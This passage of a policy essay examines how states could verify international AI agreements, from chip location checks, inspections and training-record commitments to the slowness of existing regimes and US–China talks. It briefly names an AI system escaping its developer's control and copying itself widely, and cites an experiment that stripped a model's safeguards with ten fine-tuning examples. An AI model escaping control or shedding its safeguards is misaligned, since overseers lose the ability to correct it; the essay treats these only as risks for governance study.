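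In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, and servers in several places can narrow down its location. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more smuggled chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

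The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require some form of location check on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

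The bill allows several methods, including inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that a version from March calls only for "periodic" audits, which need not be surprise visits. Even a strong American law would not be enough to verify an international agreement, because other governments would learn only what the United States chose to share, and a chip's location does not show what it is computing.

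### Watching how the chips are used

Governments could require cloud companies to check who controls each customer, as banks do, and what the customer wants the computers for. A company could count each customer's chip-hours, without looking at its data or code, and alert the regulator when the total approached a licensing threshold. Customers could split their work among several providers to stay under the threshold, so regulators in different countries would need to pool their counts.

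Data centres could also report unusual activity. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model by looking at power use, network traffic and chip activity. That result came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose a computing centre runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are AI training, and the software correctly identifies 95% of each kind. It would flag 95 of the training jobs but also 495 of the others, so about five in six alerts would be wrong. Power readings alone are less precise, because a climate simulation can look much like a training run.

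On-site inspectors can resolve many of these doubts by counting the chips, comparing them with the register, reading the logs and interviewing staff. They can also check whether declared work and idle time account for all the available chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If its owner declares 15 million chip-hours of work and can show that the chips stood idle for another 2 million, inspectors should ask about the remaining 4.6 million.

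Inspections take a lot of labour, and a visit reveals little about what happens after the inspectors leave. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore describe a stricter regime with permanent inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. The operator would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

Chips could instead record or limit their own use. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts the calculations it performs, but Nvidia designed the counter to help engineers find faults, not to stop owners from falsifying the count. Researchers have proposed a separate processor in a sealed case that would keep a more trustworthy count. Others want chips that would slow down or stop unless their digital licence was regularly renewed. These are still only designs, and Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and another four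 years to get it into enough data centres.

Engineers could equip existing data centres for monitoring sooner by attaching devices to the network cables between chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that a focused effort might produce such devices within months. Manufacturers could make them with older production methods, so that rival governments could inspect them together more easily. Modern AI chips are too complex for anyone to examine their whole structure without destroying them.

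Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They expect the strongest versions to need redesigned equipment around the chips, and note that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. Research is advancing, though. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way for an operator to show that a known group of computers ran no undeclared work, even if the two sides do not trust any of the same processors. The paper does not address how to find hidden computers.

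A company's internal use of its AI models is harder to govern than training. Outsiders cannot learn about models a company keeps to itself by examining its public products, and most of the proposed hardware controls focus on training. A company that reported its training run honestly could still use the finished model in secret for cyberattacks or risky research. Complete records of a data centre's activity would help, but Ansari finds that nobody has worked out a full system for governing the compute that models use after training.

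### Which tools suit a treaty?

Ansari rates each mechanism by how ready it is and where it would be most useful. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. The table shows some of the most important ratings.

| Mechanism | Most useful for | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Domestic rules | Usable now |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Domestic rules | Near-term |
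| Software that recognises AI training | Domestic rules | Usable now if operators cooperate |
| Location checks on chips | Agreements between two states | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Treaty | Usable now for rough detection |
| On-site inspection | Treaty | Usable now |
| Register of chips | Treaty | Near-term |
| Chips that count their calculations | Treaty | Needs research |
| Technical proof of how a developer trained a model | Treaty | Needs research |
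| Chips that stop without a licence | Treaty | Needs research |
| Joint approval of each training run by several governments | Treaty | Speculative |

A national regulator can order a cloud company to hand over its records and punish it for lying. A foreign government can do neither, so it wants evidence that does not depend on trusting the company or its home state. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature, and estimates that the most critical ones will take six to eight years or more. If other countries learn to make advanced chips in the meantime, today's producers will lose much of their power to require the new hardware.

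The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and they may understate what governments could do soon. Governments can use inspection now, and a register needs no scientific breakthrough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, two governments that cannot trust a meter inside a chip can send people to watch the building that houses it. Harack and colleagues think rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. That estimate assumes political will, which they describe as essential.

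### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector with enough access to catch a cheat may also be able to steal from an honest developer. A data centre can hold model weights, training methods, customers' data and evidence of how an intelligence agency uses AI. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, because the openness that proves a state's compliance may also make it less secure. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to leading developers' technology.

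*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports research on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Cooperation on the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

One remedy is to use national inspectors, as the plan for an International AI Organization does. This protects secrets well and suits states that already trust one another's institutions, but it gives little reassurance when the government itself is suspected of cheating. The United States would probably not accept a Chinese inspector's word that a Chinese military laboratory was obeying the rules, and China would have the same doubts about an American inspector.

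Limited-disclosure methods would let foreign governments check a claim without seeing the material behind it. Many of these methods use a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string does not reveal the file's contents, but anyone who later receives the file can use the string to confirm that the owner has not changed it.

A developer could save copies of its model at regular points during training and publish a commitment to each one. Afterwards, inspectors would choose some stretches of training at random, rerun them and see whether each saved copy led to the next. Suppose the record has 1,000 stretches and the developer falsified 50 of them. Inspectors who reran 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch:

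1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Inspectors could check the record of a training run without repeating the whole run. But a correct record of one run would not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours. The method is also not yet secure and efficient enough for frontier models.

Somebody has to rerun the training on a computer that must handle the developer's secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build, inspect and guard together. The developer would send its encrypted model and records there, and the other government would send its tests, which it could also keep secret so that the developer could not prepare for them. The data centre would release only the result, such as "passed" or "exceeded the training limit".

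The two sides would have to agree on where to put this building and what would happen to it if one left the agreement. They would also have to trust its defences against the world's best hackers. For armed forces that do not want to reveal where their computers are, Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors could examine and seal a container before the owner moved it to an undisclosed place.

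Chips that other states can switch off would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over every country that buys from them. Designers could require the approval of several governments before anyone disabled a chip, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Close monitoring also threatens the privacy of ordinary users, and a repressive government could misuse a register of who owns computers. Limiting the rules to very large amounts of compute would reduce this intrusion but would miss smaller projects.

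Hardware can be useful without being tamper-proof. Ansari argues for tamper-evident designs, in which tampering leaves signs that inspectors can find later. A government with excellent laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing this to thousands without leaving evidence would be much harder. However, a government that influenced the factory could weaken a whole production run.

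### What would stay hidden

The largest gap is military projects, which the International AI Organization would leave out. Better technology would only partly close it. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a very limited degree today and to a limited degree after five years of work, because weapons move around and armed forces will not let a rival examine the software that guides them. A large data centre that trains military models is easier to monitor in principle, but its owner would have to admit that it exists.

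States can look for undeclared data centres without the host country's permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips. Their figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. If a government works hard at concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

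How much this matters depends on the limit states choose. Assume each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a realistic rate for an H100.

| Hidden chips | Calculations in three months | Calculations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

The smaller site would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations within a few weeks. It would need about eight years to reach the limit of 10²⁷ in Forethought's draft treaty, while the larger site would need most of a year. States therefore have a fair chance of verifying a high limit but very little chance of verifying a low one, even though a low limit would cover more of the dangerous models.

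People may reveal what satellites miss, since a large project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, alongside national intelligence work. If satellites, whistleblowers and spies each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a hidden site, there would be a 78% chance that at least one succeeded. But the methods are not fully independent, because a small and loyal staff makes both leaks and spying less likely to succeed.

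Even uncertain detection can deter cheating. If a government would gain 2 points from a secret project and lose 5 if exposed, it should expect a net loss whenever the chance of exposure is above 40%. This reasoning fails if the government expects to gain a decisive lead before anyone finds out.

None of these methods would reliably detect work that uses little compute. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it, and someone with a stolen or published copy can skip the original training. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because checking smaller ones could mean monitoring consumer computers. Chip registers and inspections can help states check one another's largest projects, but states would also have to protect the weights of dangerous models from theft or release,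 and rely on ordinary police and intelligence work once a model is in circulation.

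## Are these regimes too slow and too leaky for AI?

Detecting a violation helps only if states can respond before the harm is done. The regimes that states might copy respond slowly, and all of them let many violations through.

### Years against weeks

FATF (2022) set a six-year cycle for its current round of country evaluations, down from an average of ten years for earlier rounds, and gave each country three years to fix its main faults. The minimum tax also took about ten years. The OECD and G20 began their project on profit shifting (BEPS) in 2013, and the first minimum taxes applied to profits earned in 2024.

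AI developers release major models within weeks of each other. On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, and Amazon published those of another, Ergo, on 1 December (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

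| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| From the start of the BEPS project to the first minimum taxes | About 11 years |
| FATF's current evaluation cycle | 6 years |
| Time a country has to fix its main faults | 3 years |
| Google's last four model releases | 7 weeks |

A developer that released a major model every two months would release 18 in the three years a country spent fixing its faults, and 36 in the six years between evaluations.

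Counting releases overstates the pace of change, because many models are small improvements. Gemini 4 Neon scored one point higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index. The comparison is also a little unfair to FATF, because its reviewers judge a country's authorities, and a competent AI regulator could test each new model without waiting for foreign reviewers. But a regulator that lost its best staff just after a good evaluation could work badly for six years before the next one, and then have three more years to recover.

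### When one failure is enough

Rules against money laundering and tax evasion can be useful even if they miss many offenders, but a single AI failure might be catastrophic.

Suppose ten criminal groups have copies of a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is 89%. A regime that stopped five of the groups would lower it only to 67%. But if each group had a 0.1% chance, stopping five would cut the total risk from about 1% to 0.5%. A leaky regime is therefore worth having when any single leak is unlikely to end in disaster, and is least useful when a leak would probably cause one.

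The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose each capable state has a 2% chance every year of a serious lapse, such as letting thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model. If the lapses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* states has one is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each state independently has a 2% chance of a lapse each year, the chance of at least one lapse is about 6% a year for three states and about 55% for forty. For forty states to get that risk down to 6%, each would have to cut its own chance of a lapse by a factor of about 13, to about 0.15%.

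Both assumptions are only illustrative. Real states differ widely in competence, and their lapses may not be independent. If forty regulators relied on the same faulty test, they could all miss the same danger. Years with no lapse would then be more common, but in a bad year many states would lapse at once.

A lapse also need not lead to catastrophe. If one lapse in 20 did, forty states would face a risk of about 4% a year and three states about 0.3%. States can lower these risks by containing lapses as well as preventing them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect coordinated response, although even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to guarantee containment. In the example, halving each state's annual chance of a lapse to 1% would still leave a 33% chance of at least one lapse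 a year among forty states.

### Why more states come to matter

The number of capable states depends partly on the cost of reaching a given capability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score and more slowly later.

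These are the costs of running a finished model. They affect how many people can use a dangerous model once they have access to it, but a company that wants to build its own must also pay for training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates, as a best guess, that better methods and data reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed capability tenfold each year. The evidence is poor, and the estimate's 80% range runs from twofold to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, which relies on weights its author chose for different capability levels.

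The next table assumes that a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reach at first and that this cost falls tenfold each year. The numbers of states are invented, and each state again has a 2% yearly chance of a serious lapse.

| Years after the first such model | Training cost | States whose companies could pay | Yearly chance of at least one lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | 3 | 6% |
| 1 | $100m | 10 | 18% |
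| 2 | $10m | 40 | 55% |

If costs fell 50-fold a year, they would reach $10 million in about 14 months. If they only halved each year, that would take more than six and a half years, long enough for a full FATF cycle. Whether a slow regime could keep up therefore depends on how fast costs fall, which nobody knows well.

Open weights, which anyone can download, let other countries skip the cost of training. Raschka measured how long open models took to match the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Ergo was 175. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures compare only publicly available models, so the lag behind companies' unreleased models may be longer.

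For cyberattacks, the lag seems to be somewhat longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks and simulated company networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of the networks completely. On that network, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Each attempt cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed model.

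It is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the lag of a later model, GLM-5.3, by a different method. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But even a seven-month lag is about a tenth as long as FATF's evaluation cycle.

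### What happens to a fixed compute threshold?

The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Epoch AI's data show how outdated such a threshold can become. A higher score in the last column means a more capable model.

| Model | Estimated training calculations | Above 10²⁵? | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 126 |
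| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | 148 |

The older model is above the threshold, while the much more capable new one is below it, and anyone can download the new one.

The limit of 10²⁷ calculations in Forethought's draft treaty would have the same problem. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer could match a model trained at that limit with 10²⁵ calculations two years later. To keep covering models that capable, regulators would have to lower the limit a hundredfold. They would then have many more developers to supervise, and the hardware checks that states could use on one another work best for very large projects.

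A fixed compute limit would still catch the newest and largest models, because the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The limit would miss later models that reach the same capability with less compute. Regulators could set the limit by tested capability instead, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. States would probably need a compute limit to identify large projects in advance and capability tests to catch smaller models before release.

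Neither limit would catch people who modify a model after its release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to a closed model through OpenAI's service, so closed models are vulnerable too. But OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses its service, while nobody can cut off someone with a downloaded copy.

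### Faster standards and separate alerts

Committees can update soft law without a new treaty, which is one reply to the charge that these regimes are too slow. FATF last updated its assessment methodology in October 2025 and amended its procedures in June 2026. The European Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new AI Act.

Committees can still be slow to put changes into practice. FATF adopted its current methodology in 2022 but did not begin evaluations under it until 2024, and countries still in follow-up from the previous round use the 2013 version. An AI committee would have to act faster. States could let technical experts revise test methods and compute limits every three months, with each change taking effect unless a majority of governments objected.

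Frequent revision would also help with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may expose people to serious harm. A rule that expired after a year unless the committee renewed it would make an early mistake easier to correct. But frequent changes would burden small regulators, which might still be learning the previous rules.

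Emergency alerts can run separately from country reviews. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak could be an international emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so governments do not have to argue about terms during a crisis. Mengesha recommends adapting such arrangements to AI. The emergency channel that the United States and China are developing could carry some of these alerts.

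Mengesha also proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud companies and governments would file plans for specific emergencies in advance. For example, a cloud company could promise to search its computers for a stolen model within hours of a warning, and a developer could promise to supply the information needed to recognise it. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they broke their promises.

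Nuclear and health authorities learned to coordinate over decades, partly from disasters. Mengesha doubts that states can safely learn this way with AI, because failures could be more severe and leave less time to respond. Governments would therefore need to practise before a real emergency. They would still need controls before release, even with well-rehearsed alerts.

### Can states buy enough time?

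Frontier development is still concentrated, so an agreement could start with a few states. According to figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China has about 15%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in northern China has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The cost of training a frontier model is also rising about 3.5-fold a year, even as older capabilities get cheaper. New dangers are therefore likely to appear first in very few countries.

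That gives other states time to prepare. Suppose hospitals and power companies need nine months to repair weaknesses that a new closed model can exploit, and an open model matches it after five months. They would be exposed for four months, and an agreement to delay the release of open models this capable by four months would close that gap. But one developer that refused to wait could defeat the agreement, and governments have not settled how to treat open models. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

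Restrictions on chips leak too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The restrictions can still slow a project by making chips scarcer and more expensive, although China's smaller share of computing power does not prove that they have.

Gomes objects that restrictions can move AI work out of sight, because users may turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers or unsupervised models, and that poorer countries lose one of their few ways to build their own AI services. This is a good reason to offer restricted countries supervised access to useful models. It is a weaker reason to publish a model that can help make a biological weapon, because that would endanger every country, including the poorer ones.

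The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks of learning about it. Protection against a new pathogen can require vaccines, factories and better hospital ventilation, so a delay of several months would achieve much less.

### Which risks suit these regimes?

The older regimes suit AI harms that are frequent and do limited damage each time, such as fraud, non-consensual sexual images and unreliable commercial products. Regulators can learn from past cases, penalties can change later behaviour, and stopping half the harm brings roughly half the benefit of stopping all of it. Slow country reviews can also help with weak regulators and careless security at AI companies, because these problems often last for years. But a regulator's good grade should lapse if an incident or a sudden loss of staff gives other states reason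 to doubt it.

Most cyberattacks fall in between. Companies can recover from many of them and fix the weaknesses the attackers used, so delays and shared alerts are valuable. An attack that shut down a country's power grid for weeks would be much harder to recover from.

These regimes are least suited to irreversible dangers, such as a published model that can help a novice start a pandemic, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control and copies itself widely. Neither a deadline for reform nor a late penalty can undo such a failure. National regulators would need the power to act before release and to stop dangerous work within hours. Peer review could check that they have this power and use it, but regulators would have to act long before the next review.

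## Can coordination work while the United States and China are rivals?

The anti-money-laundering and tax regimes grew from a core of rich states that controlled much of the financial system. The G7 countries could found FATF with a few partners and write the rules before others joined, because a country that stayed outside still needed dollars and foreign banks. The founding states also broadly agreed on what they wanted. An AI regime without the United States or China would not cover many of the leading developers, and each of those governments wants to stay ahead of the other.

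The closest equivalent to the old financial core is the group of places that produce advanced chips. American companies design most of them, Taiwan manufactures them, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply essential machines and memory. All five take part in Pax Silica, an initiative that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to protect the supply chains behind AI. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

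These members could deny chips to almost anyone, but they came together to compete with China, not to make AI safer. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, described it in remarks published by the Hudson Institute as part of winning the AI race and making American-led systems the world's default. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a related declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

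Some Pax Silica members want stricter safety rules. Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom all signed the Paris Declaration, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists all five as members. They could ask the group to use its control of chips for safety, but the group could do little without American consent.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

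American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi agreed to launch new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials argue that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This reason for talking is self-interested, so it could hold even when relations are bad.

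Negotiators discussed AI again on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the wider trade consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive". The visit ended on 25 September with an agreement on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own version of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

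| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| **Status of the talks** | Already established | The two sides agree to establish them |
| **Next meeting** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Purpose of the channel** | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence." According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, although the Chinese text does not use it. The difference may be harmless, but researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who read the American text that way could decide that the theft of a present-day model did not count as an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear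 which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

China's Foreign Ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the crisis mechanisms and working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

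About six weeks later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, Trump promised not to allow strong regulations that would control and suppress the technology.

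Bessent described a further agreement the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If a warship's defences selected and fired at incoming drones without human involvement, they would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one.

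Trump and Bessent gave these accounts in television interviews, which do not commit China to any wording. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place separately from the summit. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

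### Chips and copied models

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. He also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

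Export controls can slow a rival, but they encourage cooperation only if the United States is willing to relax them in return. Suppose China would lose 2 points by following a common safety standard and gain 3 from access to better chips. It would expect to gain overall only if it thought its chance of getting the chips was above two in three. If Chinese factories improved until access to foreign chips was worth only 1.5 points, even a guaranteed offer would be too small.

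American leverage may therefore shrink with time, although nobody knows how quickly. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expect the two countries to approach parity in AI more broadly, and think China could lead in large language models by 2030, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026).

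The limits on rented chips can also make verification harder. When a Chinese developer rents computers in Malaysia, a cloud company outside China holds the records. If the limits lead the developer to move the work to a data centre at home, foreign regulators lose that source of information.

The two governments also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that, at talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

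The dispute makes joint safety work harder, because testers need to ask a model thousands of questions, and someone could use the answers to copy it. An American company that let a Chinese institute test its newest model would worry about where the answers went. A jointly guarded data centre, like the one Harack and colleagues propose, could ease that worry.

The case for restraint also depends on how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If that is right, American companies could slow down without losing much of their lead, since their rivals would have less to copy. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor among several. If they are right, Chinese companies would keep advancing while American ones slowed down, so an agreement would have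 to restrain both.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, the United States and several Pax Silica partners signed a declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. Early accounts, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), counted nine governments, but *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) put the final number at ten. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

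The signatories will identify sensitive technologies and facilities, share information about weak points in their supply chains, and try to prevent transfers that could give other states a military or intelligence advantage. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, including one on technology security, but notes that the text does not settle what the groups will do or how they will be funded. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that money the government had committed or spent.

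The State Department has invited bids, offering up to $50 million, for a related system that would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to pick out risky cargo, starting in Panama. If the system could follow sealed boxes of chips across borders, governments could use its records to keep a chip register up to date, which could help with AI safety. As of November, Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed that anyone had won the contract.

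The declaration does not name China, but Jiji Press described it as a message to Beijing before the summit in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026). In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), two writers for the state-run Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the ten governments of building an exclusive "small circle". They warned that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation, and argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone.

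Critics cited by Bean call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and note that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, a member, protested against a proposed technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

### Three routes to wider participation

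States could start with allies, with the two rivals, or with two separate groups that learn to accept some of each other's work.

| Route | What an outsider gains by joining | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A club of allies that later admits China | Chips, customers and a say in the rules | The club withholds the reward, or China no longer needs it |
| A US–China deal that others join | Early warnings and less danger from the two leading states | A trade or military crisis, or a capable state that refuses |
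| Two blocs with some mutual recognition | Less repeated testing for companies that sell in both | Companies choose the easier bloc |

### A club of allies that later admits China

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the precedent for starting with allies and bringing in China later. China became an observer in 2005 and a full member in 2007, after assessors had examined its laws and practice. Chinese banks had to meet many of FATF's standards to do business abroad, so membership gave China a say in rules that already affected it.

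An AI club could offer a similar bargain. Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and a few large markets would adopt the same minimum standard, review one another and give any country that met the standard better access to chips and customers. They would have to publish the conditions in advance and name the chips on offer. Without a firm commitment, China would have good reason to suspect that the club would add a new condition as soon as China met the old ones.

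Pax Silica would be poorly suited to this in its present form. FATF wanted every country to adopt its rules, including countries its members disliked. Pax Silica aims to reduce dependence on China, so a member that argued for giving China advanced chips would be working against that aim. The allies would need a separate agreement on safety, even if many of the same governments signed it.

Their ability to put pressure on China is also weaker than the G7's was. A bank cannot easily replace the dollar, but Chinese companies already build highly capable models with fewer and weaker chips. China also has its own organisation in Shanghai, which gives other countries an alternative to a Western club. The United States, which negotiated an exemption from the minimum tax, might also demand one from an AI standard. China would then probably not accept a stricter standard for itself.

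Smaller countries outside the club would have more reason to join. A country without its own chip industry or leading AI developer needs foreign technology and gives up little by accepting inspections. The club could therefore grow to include most of the world but not the state whose membership matters most.

### A bilateral deal that others join

Coordination that starts with rivals has a precedent in the Cold War. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals. That summer, they and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. More than 100 other countries joined the ban, although France and China refused and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

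The negotiators had chosen a rule that each side could check from outside. For AI, the clearest equivalent may be a rule on publishing model weights. The United States and China could each promise to stop their companies from publishing the weights of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Both governments would learn of a breach almost at once and could test the model themselves, without anyone having to inspect a data centre. Testers might disagree about borderline models, and the rule would not cover models kept secret.

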